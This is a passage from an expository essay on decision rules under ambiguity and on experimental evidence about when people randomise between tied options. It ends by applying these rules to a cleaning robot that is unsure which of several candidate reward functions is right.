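Maxmin expected utility depends only on the worst case. Three less extreme rules also assign the coin flip a value of 50, but they can assign the bets different values than maxmin does.

| Rule | Calculation for the bet on red | Each bet | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
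| Maxmin | Lowest expected utility | 30 | 50 |
| Best and worst cases, with 3/4 of the weight on the worst | (0.75 × 30) + (0.25 × 70) | 40 | 50 |
| Choquet, with a weight of 0.3 on each colour | 0.3 × 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Smooth, with a square-root function | ((√30 + √70)/2)² | 47.9 | 50 |

An agent that weights best and worst cases gives a weight of α to an option's lowest expected utility and 1 − α to its highest:

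V(f) = α × (lowest EUₚ(f)) + (1 − α) × (highest EUₚ(f))

Here each bet is worth 70 − 40α. The coin flip is worth more than a bet if α is above 1/2, the same if α is 1/2, and less if α is below 1/2.

With more than two colours, randomising can hurt even an agent that gives most of the weight to the worst case. Ellsberg imagined an urn with balls of up to ten colours in unknown proportions, and thought a significant number of people would rather bet on one of those colours than take a known 10% chance. An agent with α = 0.75 would too. Its chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, which makes the bet worth 25 to it. If it picks the colour uniformly at random, its chance of winning is 10% whatever the urn contains, and the bet is worth only 10. With two colours in completely unknown proportions, each bet is also worth 25 to this agent, but choosing between them with a coin flip is worth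 50.

Choquet expected utility, which is due to Schmeidler, has the same form as Buchak's formula. The difference is that the agent gives a weight directly to each event, instead of transforming its probability:

V(f) = u₁ + v(E₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + v(Eₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The utilities run from worst to best, Eᵢ is the event that f yields at least uᵢ, and v(Eᵢ) is the weight of that event. Certainty has a weight of 1 and impossibility 0, but the weights of red and black need not add up to 1. In Schmeidler's version, the agent first works out what the coin flip is worth for each colour of ball. This is 50 for both colours, so the weights don't affect the coin flip's value. The coin flip helps if the weights of red and black add up to less than 1 and hurts if they add up to more. For example, an agent that gave each colour a weight of 0.6 would value each bet at 60 but the coin flip at only 50.

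The smooth model, from the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, has the agent judge how likely each possible mixture of balls is. Suppose it thinks the urn is equally likely to hold 30 red balls or 70. For each case, it calculates the expected utility of an option and applies a function φ to the result. It then averages the two results and reverses φ to get back to units of utility:

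V(f) = φ⁻¹(average of φ(EUₚ(f)))

If φ is concave, the agent dislikes expected utilities that vary with the contents of the urn. The coin flip has an expected utility of 50 in both cases, so φ has no effect on it. If φ is a square-root function, the benefit of tossing the coin is only about 2.1. If φ(x) = −1/x, which curves more sharply, each bet is worth 42 and the benefit is 8. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximises expected utility and there is no benefit.

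### Rules that leave the bets unranked

Under the economist Truman Bewley's unanimity rule, an agent prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. The agent has no preference between red and black, because red is better if its chance is 0.7 and worse if its chance is 0.3. For the same reason, it has no preference between either bet and the coin flip. These missing preferences are called preferential gaps. Adding a unit to the prize for red would not make the agent prefer red to black, but it would make a maxmin agent do so.

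The coin flip still leaves fewer gaps in the agent's ranking. An agent that follows Bewley's rule cannot rank the bet on red against any certain amount between 30 and 70. But it prefers the coin flip to any certain amount below 50, and prefers any certain amount above 50 to the coin flip. If it already has a ticket for red, however, it has no reason to swap it for the coin flip. Bewley suggested that such an agent keeps what it has unless something else is better under every probability.

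The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. Red has the highest expected utility if the chance of red is 0.7, and black does if it is 0.3. The rule permits the coin flip only because the set includes 0.5, where all three options tie at 50. It does not rank the three options.

Bewley's and Levi's rules differ when the agent can also choose a certain 45. If it cannot toss a coin, Bewley's rule permits the 45, since neither bet is better under every probability. Levi's rule forbids the 45 because it is never the best option. The bet on red is worth at least 50 if the chance of red is at least 0.5, and the bet on black is worth more than 50 otherwise. If the agent can toss a coin, Bewley's rule also forbids the 45, because letting the coin choose between the bets is worth 50 under every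 probability. More generally, when the set of probabilities has no gaps and the agent has finitely many options, an option fails Levi's test exactly when some random mixture of the others beats it under every probability.

Levi allowed the agent to choose among the permitted options by how well they protect it against the worst case. If the agent compares their lowest expected utilities, it will toss the coin. If it compares their worst possible prizes, all three options tie, because each could leave it with nothing.

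### Which comes first, the coin or the ball?

The calculations so far treat the coin toss as coming after the draw. The agent sees the ball, and whatever its colour, she has an even chance of winning. If she sees the coin first, she then holds a bet on red or a bet on black, each worth 30 to a maxmin agent. Saito (2011) argues in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* that people would treat these two situations differently.

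He compares Raiffa's coin flip with one that simply pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails. For each colour of ball, the two are identical, since both give an even chance of 100. For each side of the coin, they are not. Raiffa's coin flip gives her a bet worth 30 either way, while the other gives her 100 or nothing, which averages 50. Economists had usually followed a 1963 paper by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann in assuming that the order makes no difference. Saito drops this assumption and gives the two ways of looking at the coin flip weights of δ and 1 − δ:

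V(coin flip) = (δ × 50) + ((1 − δ) × 30) = 30 + 20δ

If δ is 1, Raiffa is right. If δ is 0, the toss has no benefit, and if δ is negative, the agent would rather not toss. In the later paper, δ runs from 0 to 1. Saito interprets it as the agent's belief that tossing a coin removes the ambiguity, and regards both extremes as legitimate.

Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, give another reason to doubt Raiffa. One can also describe his coin flip as a gamble in which the ball determines whether she bets on heads or on tails. Both of those bets have known chances, but someone who dislikes ambiguity might object to having her bet depend on a draw from an urn with unknown contents. In their version of Choquet expected utility, the agent values what she would hold after each side of the coin and then averages, so the coin flip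 is worth 30. They regard the two orders, coin first or ball first, as equally plausible in general.

But it seems wrong to call this a matter of belief when the coin is fair and has no connection with the urn. The coin will match the ball half the time whether the urn holds 30 red balls or 70, and whether she sees the coin or the ball first. The order matters more if the contents of the urn can depend on the toss. A hostile dealer who fills the urn after seeing the coin can put in 30 red balls if she is betting on red and 70 if she is betting on black. The coin then doesn't protect her, because she wins only 30% of the time.

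In Ke and Zhang's (2020) *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, the benefit of a coin flip depends on how the unknown probability comes about. The agent believes that nature picks a scenario, which is a set of probabilities, before she moves and picks one probability from that set afterwards. For each scenario, she takes the lowest value of each bet and averages these values. The coin flip is worth the lowest of these averages.

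| What nature has settled before the toss | Scenarios | Value of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chance of red | Each single chance from 0.3 to 0.7 | 50 |
| Only which colour is in the majority, if either is | 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 |
| Nothing more than the original limits | 0.3 to 0.7 | 30 |

In the middle row, if red is in the minority, a bet on red could be worth as little as 30, but a bet on black is worth at least 50, so the average is 40. Either bet alone is worth 30 in every row. In Ellsberg's example the balls are already in the urn, so the top row applies unless the agent suspects a trick.

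Akita and Nakamura argue that people who dislike ambiguity may value a coin flip between two bets less than either bet if the coin lands before the bets are decided. Someone betting on the weather in Athens has to think about only that city, but someone who will toss a coin between bets on Athens and Beijing has to think about both. In their model, the agent chooses how to think about her uncertainty, sometimes at a loss of utility, but must think about the whole gamble in the same way.

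In one example, the chance of an event could be anything from 0 to 1, and an agent can narrow that range for free to any range half as wide. If the event is drawing a red ball from an urn of red and black balls, she can value a bet on red at 50 by taking its chance to be at least 0.5, and she can value a bet on black at 50 in the same way. But she must use a single range to value a coin flip between the two bets, and under any range she picks, their average value is only 25. Her choices among plain bets match those of someone who gives red a probability of one half and maximises expected utility, and only her dislike of the coin flip sets her apart.

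### Wanting to flip again

Even when the toss gives an even chance, a maxmin agent has trouble sticking to the result. If she ignores earlier tosses, she will keep paying for new ones, as an agent with a concave risk function would, because each toss is worth 50 to her beforehand but leaves her with a ticket worth 30.

Before she sees the coin, her chance of winning is exactly one half. Once she sees it, her chance is the chance of red or the chance of black, and she knows only that each is between 0.3 and 0.7. Statisticians call this dilation. It is strange because she knows in advance that looking at the coin will make her less sure of her chances, whichever way it lands.

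If she knows which toss will be the last on offer, foresight is enough to keep her from paying for repeated tosses. She will want to take the last toss whatever happened before, so paying for earlier ones is a waste, and she waits and tosses once. If another toss is always on offer, she can't reason this way because there is no last toss to reason back from.

Even if she foresees that a dealer will offer 31 for her ticket after the coin lands, she will accept, because the ticket will then be worth only 30 to her. Before the toss, she would have refused to give up the coin flip for less than 50. The sale lowers her expected utility by 19, however many red balls the urn holds. If she foresees the offer, she would pay up to 19 to keep the coin covered until the dealer has left. The agent in Allais's example turned down free information for a similar reason.

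A resolute agent would toss once, keep the ticket and ignore the dealer. The gambler in front of Doody's two doors gave up nothing by being resolute, because she was indifferent between the prizes when she reached them. The maxmin agent has to refuse 31 for a ticket that she now values at 30. She could instead treat the toss as still part of her gamble and think of her ticket as a bet on whatever the coin selected, which had an even chance of winning from the start. But she would then value a ticket for red at 50 if a coin had selected it and at 30 if someone had given it to her.

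Sticking to the coin is easier if all she can do afterwards is change colour. While red and black are exactly tied, she can follow the coin without going against any preference. Saito points out that this is no longer true if she slightly prefers one of them. If red pays 101, the bet on red is worth 30.3 and the coin flip 50.15. When the coin lands tails, she will want to switch from black to red, and if nothing stops her, she ends up with red every time. Knowing this, she should value the toss at only 30.3, so raising the prize for red from 100 to 101 has removed almost all the benefit of the coin.

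Saito also cites a proof by Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey that an agent with dynamically consistent preferences has no preference for randomising. Preferences are dynamically consistent if the agent still prefers her plan when the time comes to carry it out. Saito also describes a result by Christoph Kuzmics that an agent who can commit to a coin toss in her head, and thinks that it removes the ambiguity, will behave as if she did not mind ambiguity. Experimenters who pay people for one decision chosen at random may unintentionally protect them from ambiguity in the same way, as *Randomize at your own Risk* explains.

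### One agent with both attitudes

The gambler at the racetrack would pay to avoid a coin toss and the maxmin agent would pay for one, but both like state-wise averages. Half a ticket for red and half a ticket for black pay 50 whichever ball comes out, just as half of each of the gambler's bets would pay her a certain 2.5. The agents disagree about whether tossing a coin to choose a ticket is as good as splitting the stake between the two. The maxmin agent thinks it is, because she values an even chance of 100 at 50. An agent with r(p) = p² values that chance at only 25.

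Dean and Ortoleva (2017), in *Allais, Ellsberg, and preferences for hedging*, combine the two attitudes in a single model. For each state, the agent values lotteries with known chances using convex weights, as a risk-avoidant agent does in Buchak's theory. She then takes the lowest expected value across a set of probabilities for the states. (Their model also allows a set of weighting functions, where the agent uses whichever gives each lottery its lowest value, but one function is enough here.) With r(p) = p² and a chance of red from 0.3 to 0.7, she values the options as follows.

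| Option | If the ball is red | If the ball is black | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Coin flip | Even chance of 100, worth 25 | Even chance of 100, worth 25 | 25 |
| State-wise average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Their main axiom, Hedging, requires that an agent never rank an average of two tied options below either of them. They apply it to lotteries as well as to bets on unknown events. For example, suppose one bet pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $10 if it lands tails. Averaging them gives a certain amount halfway in utility between $10 and nothing, which a pessimist should welcome. Earlier versions of the axiom used coin-flip mixtures instead of averages. The choice makes no difference if the agent maximises expected utility when she knows the chances, but it matters for the agent in the table.

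She values the coin flip at 100 × r(1/2), so it helps her only if r(1/2) is more than 0.3. With r(p) = p^1.5, the flip is worth about 35 and she should toss the coin. With r(p) = p², it is worth 25 and she should not, unless she is less sure about the urn. If the chance of red could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet would be worth only 20, so the flip would help.

Raiffa's coin flip gives an even chance of winning whichever colour of ball is drawn. A bet on the known urn also gives an even chance, so the agent in this model values the two equally. She gains from tossing the coin exactly when she prefers the known urn to the unknown one, as most people in Ellsberg's example do. The agent in the table prefers the unknown urn. She values a bet on it at 30 and a bet on the known urn at 25, because she dislikes known risks more than unknown ones.

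Dean and Ortoleva allow for such agents because there is evidence that people sometimes choose this way, but they also find the condition that rules such agents out. The agent's set of probabilities must include at least one for which the weights produced by her risk function are also in the set. With r(p) = p², an even chance of red gets a weight of 0.25 if red is the better result and 0.75 if it is the worse one. A set from 0.2 to 0.8 contains both weights, so it meets the condition. A set from 0.3 to 0.7 fails because every probability in it produces at least one weight outside the set.

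An agent with r(p) = p² and a set of probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 can therefore welcome some coin flips and avoid others. She would pay up to 5 to toss a coin between red and black in the unknown urn, which replaces unknown chances with a known one. If a wheel with known chances replaced the horse race, she would pay up to 0.09375 to avoid tossing a coin between gambles f and g, which would only mix chances she already knew.

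Both the benefit and the loss depend on her judging the toss by the final prizes rather than by the ticket she will receive. If she values each ticket first and then the toss, the coin gives her a ticket worth 20 in one case and 2.125 in the other, whichever way it lands, so she neither gains nor loses by tossing. An agent who worked in steps like this would also open Door 1, since all three prizes behind it are worth 2.125 to her.

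The drawback is that she would care about how many steps a lottery takes. With r(p) = p², a 3/4 chance of 100 in a single draw is worth 56.25. She would have the same chance with a coin toss that pays 100 on heads and, on tails, gives her a second toss that also pays 100 on heads. If she values the second toss first, it is worth 25, so the whole lottery is worth 25 + (1/4 × 75) = 43.75. She would pay up to 12.5 to replace the two tosses with a single draw that has the same chance of winning.

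## What people do when options are tied

An agent who maximises expected utility can break a tie however she likes, but she will never pay to toss a coin. The gambler at the racetrack would pay to avoid the toss, and an agent who dislikes ambiguity would sometimes pay for it. Researchers have tested which of these agents people resemble, mostly by offering small bets to students. The results are hard to interpret because someone who takes one option today and the other tomorrow may be indifferent, undecided, careless or deliberately randomising.

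### Telling a tie from a gap

A small bonus on one option should settle a tie but not a preferential gap. In *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) used this test to check the philosopher Peter Schaber's claim that we toss a coin without hesitation between two exactly equal options, but consider a coin toss inappropriate when the options are only roughly equal.

Reuter and Messerli recruited 146 people online. Each person named two drinks, two events or two university courses, neither of which they could call better than the other. They then imagined a 5% discount on one. Reuter and Messerli counted the original choice as a tie if the person now thought the discounted option was better, and as a hard choice if they still thought neither was. The researchers also asked whether flipping a coin would be an appropriate way to decide.

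| Choice between | Accepted a coin flip, tie | Accepted a coin flip, hard choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 of 33 | 11 of 21 |
| Events | 18 of 24 | 11 of 14 |
| Courses | 14 of 25 | 15 of 29 |

Across all three kinds of choice, 65% accepted a coin toss for a tie and 58% for a hard choice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This counts against Schaber's claim that people generally reject a coin toss in hard cases. But the groups were so small that a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The questions were also hypothetical, so a toss had no consequences for the people answering.

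Another problem is that the test detects a gap only in someone who prefers the discounted option to the same option at full price. Reuter and Messerli checked this in a related study, and only 26 of the 64 people with hard choices had that preference. The others said the discount made no difference even when the options were otherwise identical. Yet when another 103 people made only this comparison, between 85% and 91% preferred the discount. Some people in the first group apparently ignored the discount because they had just said that the options in the hard choice were neither better nor worse than each other. Many of the "hard" choices in the table may therefore have been close to ties.

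The importance of the decision had a clearer effect. When 161 people imagined living in one of two countries they could not rank, 75% accepted a coin flip for a stay of one year, but only 50% did for a stay of 25 years. If the countries were exactly tied, the length of the stay would be no reason to reject a coin flip. People may doubt that the options in an important decision are really tied, and want to think for longer.

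Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, ask what we could learn by watching one person make the same choices many times. In their theory, indifference can explain why her choices vary if there is a complete and transitive ranking such that, from every menu, she sometimes chooses each of the top-ranked options and never chooses any other.

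Suppose someone always chooses a legal career with a pay rise over the same career without it, but chooses a clarinet career over either version half the time. Indifference cannot explain this, for the same reason as in the small-improvement argument, and Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that she is more plausibly undecided. They also describe a person who usually chooses her favourite option but occasionally experiments with another. A person's choices fit this explanation if she chooses higher-ranked options more often.

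The test for indifference is easy to pass because it depends only on whether a person ever takes each option. Someone who takes one option over another 99 times out of 100 could pass as indifferent, although she more likely prefers the first and occasionally takes the other by mistake. The test can also miss a tie, as it would with a shopper who has no preference between two cans but always takes the one on the left.

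Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, avoids some of these problems by letting people choose more than one option at a time. He analysed the choices of 273 people at a laboratory in St Andrews. Each participant saw 50 menus of two to four options and could tick as many options as they liked. Every option was a pair of £10 gift cards. At the end, each participant received some cash and a pair of gift cards from one randomly selected menu.

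| What the participant had done at that menu | How they got their cards | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked every option | At random | £2.40 |
| Ticked some options, and now took one of them | Own choice | £2.40 |
| Ticked some options, but now took a different one | Own choice | £1.20 |
| Postponed the choice (half the participants could do this) | Own choice | £2.10 |

Someone indifferent between all the options can tick them all at no cost. Postponing costs 30p and brings no new information, so someone with a complete ranking has no reason to do it. Yet 69 of the 135 people who could postpone did so at least once.

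Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that best fitted each person's choices. He treated two options as tied if the person always either ticked both or rejected both. In the model that allows for postponing, a gap in the ranking between two options means that the person never ticks either when both are on the menu. About 56% of participants came within five decisions of fitting one of his models, while simulated people who chose at random never came within 13. A complete ranking fitted 34% of participants best, and a ranking with gaps fitted 22% best. Nearly 80% of the people who fitted a model had at least one tie.

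These figures are good evidence that both ties and gaps are common, but weaker evidence about any one person. Gerasimou also analysed the two halves of the experiment separately. Among the people who could postpone a choice, a model fitted 74 well, but only 15 of them matched the same model in both halves. Another 17 went from a ranking with gaps to a complete one, perhaps because they made up their minds during the experiment.

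### Switching on purpose

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people often give different answers when they face the same choice twice. Their tastes may have changed, or they may have made a mistake. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015; final version 2017) tested a third possibility, that people vary their answers deliberately.

Subjects in the experiment chose between lotteries with known probabilities. In one part, the same question came up several times, mixed in with others, and subjects weren't told in advance that it would repeat. In another part, subjects faced each question three times in a row and knew this in advance. Only one randomly selected round counted for payment, so a subject who answered A, A and B had a two-thirds chance of playing lottery A and a one-third chance of playing B if one of those three rounds was selected.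 For some questions, subjects could also pay a small fee to have a simulated coin choose for them.

When the repeats were far apart, 90% of subjects gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repeats came in a row, 71% did. At least once, 29% paid to let a coin flip decide. Subjects switched answers or paid for the coin almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. In an unpaid questionnaire, 79% of those who had switched between consecutive repeats said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

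People who are indifferent lose nothing by switching answers, so the 71% figure does not show that people like mixtures. But exact ties are unlikely to explain most of the switching, because small differences in expected utility did little to predict who switched. The 29% who paid for the coin are better evidence that people like mixtures, since an expected-utility maximiser would not pay even at an exact tie. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they cannot rule out tastes that change from one answer to the next.

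Subjects also varied their answers in follow-up experiments that asked a single question three times. Half did so on bets with stakes ten times higher, 34% when choosing between sums of money at different dates, and 42% when deciding how to divide money between participants.

Subjects who switched were also more likely to make choices like those in Allais's example. Buchak's theory accounts for Allais's example with a convex risk function, but an agent with such a function dislikes mixtures. Agranov and Ortoleva instead use a model by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues in which the agent has several utility functions for money. For each one, she works out the certain sum that would be as good as the lottery, and she values the lottery at the lowest of these sums:

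V(lottery) = the lowest value of v⁻¹(expected value of v) for any utility function v in the set

Suppose she has two utility functions. Under the first, each dollar counts fully up to $10 and half after that. Under the second, each dollar counts fully up to $20 and a quarter after that. Lottery A gives her a 5/6 chance of $20 and otherwise nothing. Lottery B gives her a 1/3 chance of $40 and otherwise $10.

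| Option | Certain sum, first function | Certain sum, second function | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $15.00 | $16.67 | $15.00 |
| Lottery B | $20.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Coin flip | $17.50 | $15.83 | $15.83 |

The two lotteries tie, but each does badly under a different utility function, so the decision-maker values a coin flip between them at 83 cents more than either one. The model also allows Allais's choices, because a guaranteed sum is worth the same under all her utility functions, while she judges a risky lottery by the least favourable one.

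A later experiment is harder to reconcile with this model. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) gave subjects lists of questions in which one option stayed the same while the other varied, and let them randomise in any row. Most subjects randomised in most questions, over very large ranges of values. One choice was between a fixed sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility could be indifferent at only one value of the fixed sum.

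The agent with several utility functions would not gain from randomising between the sum and the lottery, whatever the sum. If she values the sum more, her least favourable function ranks the lottery below it, so mixing in the lottery makes the result worse than the sum alone. If she values the lottery more, every function ranks it above the sum, so mixing in the sum makes the result worse under each of them. The wide ranges fit better with preferential gaps. Many people seem to have no exact price for the lottery, and randomise whenever the sum is neither clearly too low nor clearly high enough.

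Some people may also randomise to avoid responsibility for the decision. Agranov and Ortoleva describe experiments by Dwenger and colleagues in which between 15% and 53% of subjects chose a lottery between the available options. Dwenger and colleagues found a similar pattern in German university admissions, where applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at once, only one of which would count. A significant fraction submitted inconsistent rankings even when they had no strategic reason to.

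*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, December 2025) reports a replication with 109 students in Rome and a new set of lotteries. The students saw each of ten pairs of lotteries four times among other questions, then three times in a row. One decision from each phase counted for payment.

| Pairs of lotteries | Answers varied, repeats far apart | Answers varied, repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
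| Easy | 34% | 20% |
| Hard | 38% | 27% |

Many students still varied their answers when they could see the repetition, so the result held up. Part of the drop between the two phases comes from the design, because four answers are more likely to differ than three. Someone who tossed a fair coin every time would vary her answers 87.5% of the time over four repeats and 75% over three.

Manghi and colleagues found that difficulty did not explain who switched. They suggest that people's attention moves between striking features of the lotteries, such as the chance of winning nothing and the chance of the top prize. If so, some of the switching comes from changing tastes. Their "easy" pairs include a 3/8 chance of 10 against a 1/8 chance of 30. Both are worth 3.75 on average, so a student who cared only about average winnings could switch between them without lowering those winnings. The experiment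 did not offer a coin flip for a fee, so it does not show whether these students would have paid to randomise.

### Random payment as a hedge

In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li measured how often 434 subjects used random payment to protect themselves against ambiguity. Subjects could bet on a known bag, which held one red and one blue chip, or an unknown bag, which held two chips that could each be either colour. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so subjects who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity.

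In the control group, each subject picked a colour and then chose one bag. Half chose the known bag. Subjects in the other groups chose a bag for each colour, and a random draw decided which choice counted. Only 25% to 29% of these subjects chose the known bag for both colours.

The random draw works like Raiffa's coin, so a subject who chooses the unknown bag for both colours has an even chance of €10.20, compared with €10 if she chooses the known bag both times. Baillon, Halevy and Li infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as a single gamble, while the rest considered each choice separately.

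People choosing at random would produce almost the same figures, since they would take the known bag half the time in a single choice and take it both times in a quarter of pairs of choices. They would also choose every combination of bags equally often, but the subjects did not. In the groups that made just two choices, 72 of the 174 subjects took the unknown bag twice, while only 15 took the unknown bag for red and the known bag for blue.

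Whether the random draw came before or after the chips made no significant difference. This is evidence against models in which the value people place on a coin flip depends on when it happens. A follow-up with 215 subjects tested Ke and Zhang's idea that a coin toss cannot protect anyone if the contents of the bag are settled afterwards. Even when the experimenters filled the unknown bag after the random draw, subjects avoided ambiguity 11 percentage points less often than those who made a single choice. The evidence is weak (p = 0.093), partly because the pandemic ended the experiment early.

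The follow-up also looked for people who toss a coin in their heads. If these people think like the agent in Ke and Zhang's model, they should be more wary of the unknown bag when the experimenters fill it after the choice is made. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports no evidence of this, which suggests that few people use an imaginary coin unprompted.

### Explaining the hedge to people

People might fail to hedge because they do not want to or because they do not see how. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2024) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Students in California made a single choice with a $10 prize. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls. The other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Students could bet on white, green or yellow. Some could also choose a coin flip between green and yellow, which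 a fellow student would carry out after drawing the balls.

The coin flip wins 50% of the time whatever the second box contains, while white wins 49% of the time. With only one prize, any agent that prefers a higher chance of winning, including the racetrack gambler and the maxmin agent, should rank the coin flip above white.

Before choosing, some students watched a short video that showed why the coin flip wins half the time. Others watched one that showed that neither heads nor tails, taken separately, gives a known chance of winning. A third group watched both. Students without a coin option watched versions about an imaginary coin.

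| Options and videos | Students | White | Green or yellow | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coin, no video | 58 | 45% | 55% | – |
| No coin, both videos | 60 | 58% | 42% | – |
| Coin, no video | 54 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Coin, first video | 48 | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| Coin, second video | 44 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Coin, both videos | 56 | 23% | 21% | 55% |

Among students who were offered the coin flip but shown no video, 37% still bet on white. In earlier experiments that offered this hedge, even fewer people took it. The share of students who chose the coin flip more than doubled when they were shown both videos. The videos contained no new facts about the boxes or the prizes, so many students must have misunderstood the options at first.

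Kuzmics and colleagues also argue that ambiguity aversion persists after reflection, because the videos made white more popular when there was no coin and less popular when there was one. The evidence for the increase without a coin is weak, because the rise from 45% to 58% could be chance and they decided to compare the groups with and without a coin only after seeing the data. Besides explaining the coin, the videos may have drawn attention to it. Students who saw only the second video chose the coin flip more often than those who saw none, even though that video presents an argument against the hedge.

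A student who maximises expected utility and thinks green and yellow equally likely is indifferent between green, yellow and the coin flip, so she may choose any of them. Choosing the coin flip therefore does not show that a student dislikes ambiguity.

People who dislike ambiguity seem to randomise more. *Hedging Against Ambiguity?* (2023) reports that more ambiguity-averse participants were more likely to choose a mixture over a single bet. But they did not randomise more when there was more ambiguity, nor did they respond to changes in how the bets were related. A coin flip protects a maxmin agent only for some pairs of bets, so some participants may have randomised without checking whether it would help.

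### Which explanation fits

A convex risk function is a poor fit for the experiments with known chances. An agent with such a function who treats three consecutive answers as one gamble should give the same answer each time, unless the lotteries offer the same chances of every prize. But 71% of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects switched at least once between consecutive repeats. However, the experiment with the bags suggests that about half of people consider each decision separately, and they can switch between tied lotteries without noticing that they are mixing them, even if they would dislike the mixture. The subjects who paid to have a coin decide are clearer counterexamples, unless they paid to avoid having to decide.

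None of these experiments charged people for avoiding a coin toss, so someone with the racetrack gambler's preferences would look much like someone who maximises expected utility and has a clear favourite. A direct test would be to find two gambles that a subject ranks equally, tell her that a coin will decide between them, and offer to sell her the right to take one without the toss.

Ambiguity aversion cannot explain why people mix lotteries with known odds. It explains the choices between bags much better, because subjects gave up 20 cents to avoid the unknown bag and did so about half as often when random payment protected them. Misunderstanding explains much of the choice between the two boxes, where almost a quarter of students still bet on white after watching both videos and having time to review them. It explains less in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, where subjects hardly ever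 switched when one lottery was clearly better.

For lotteries with known chances, indecision is the best single explanation of why people randomise. It explains why they do so over wide ranges and mainly when neither option is clearly better. But a preferential gap only makes a coin toss acceptable, without giving anyone a reason to pay for one. The people who paid must have had another motive, such as hedging between different ways of valuing money or avoiding responsibility for the choice.

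## Acting on several candidate reward functions

An artificial agent with several candidate reward functions can treat which one is right as an unknown state of the world. It can then use any of the rules for choosing under risk or ambiguity, but those rules handle ties differently. For example, the cleaning robot at the cluttered desk has a first candidate that gives 10 points for clearing the desk and a second that gives 10 for leaving the papers alone, and it treats the two as equally likely to be right.

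### Averaging hides the disagreement

The simplest approach is to maximise expected reward over the candidates. Call the candidates r₁ and r₂, and their probabilities p₁ and p₂. Averages can be taken in either order, so for any action:

p₁ × E[r₁] + p₂ × E[r₂] = E[p₁r₁ + p₂r₂]

The expression in the last bracket is a single reward function, the mean of the candidates. An agent that maximises expected reward over its candidates therefore acts as if it were certain that the mean function is right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point this out in an appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* and conclude that an agent has to plan in some other way if its uncertainty about the reward is to affect its actions.

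Under the mean function, the robot's two actions tie at 5, and both also tie with any action that scores 5 under each candidate. The robot gives the same rank to an action that is certainly mediocre and one that is either perfect or worthless, so it may use any rule to choose between them. A tiny bonus for clearing the desk would make the robot clear it, despite an even chance that a clear desk is worth almost nothing.

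This result assumes that the robot will learn nothing more about which function is right before it acts. Suppose instead that it can ask the owner what she wants and then do as she says, but loses 1 point for asking. The desk will score 10 under whichever function is right, so asking is worth 9. A robot that kept only the mean function would wrongly value asking at 4, because that function scores a clear desk and untouched papers at 5 each.

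*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) studies a game in which a person tells the agent the objective only after it has started to act. The agent still maximises its expected performance over the plausible objectives, but now it has a reason to keep its options open. If the owner will be home in an hour and the robot cannot put the papers back exactly as they were, it should leave them alone for now because it can still clear the desk later. The two actions are no longer tied, even though the candidate reward functions and their probabilities are the same.

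### Four rules for one desk

Suppose the owner is away and can't answer the robot's questions, and nobody else can either. The robot has a third action, stacking the papers neatly without changing their order, which scores 4 under each candidate reward function. It could choose by expected reward, worst-case reward, regret or REU. An action's regret under a reward function is the best action's reward minus its own. Minimax regret selects the action whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. For REU, the robot uses the risk function r(p) = p².

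| Action | First function | Second function | Average | Lowest | Largest regret | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear the desk | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| B: leave the papers | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| C: stack the papers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

If the robot cannot toss a coin, expected reward permits A or B, and the other three rules select C. If it can, the worst-case rule and minimax regret select a coin flip between A and B, which has an expected score of 5 whichever reward function is right. No mixture that includes C does better by either rule. REU still selects C, because the coin flip gives the same even chance of 10 or nothing as A or B alone.

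The 5 in the bottom row is an average over the two sides of the coin. The owner will come home to one desk, and it will be worth either 10 or nothing to her. If she wants to avoid the zero, the coin does not help, and C is the only safe action. For her, the worst-case rule with randomising looks too optimistic. (As with the maxmin agent's coin, it also matters whether the worst case can depend on how the coin lands.)

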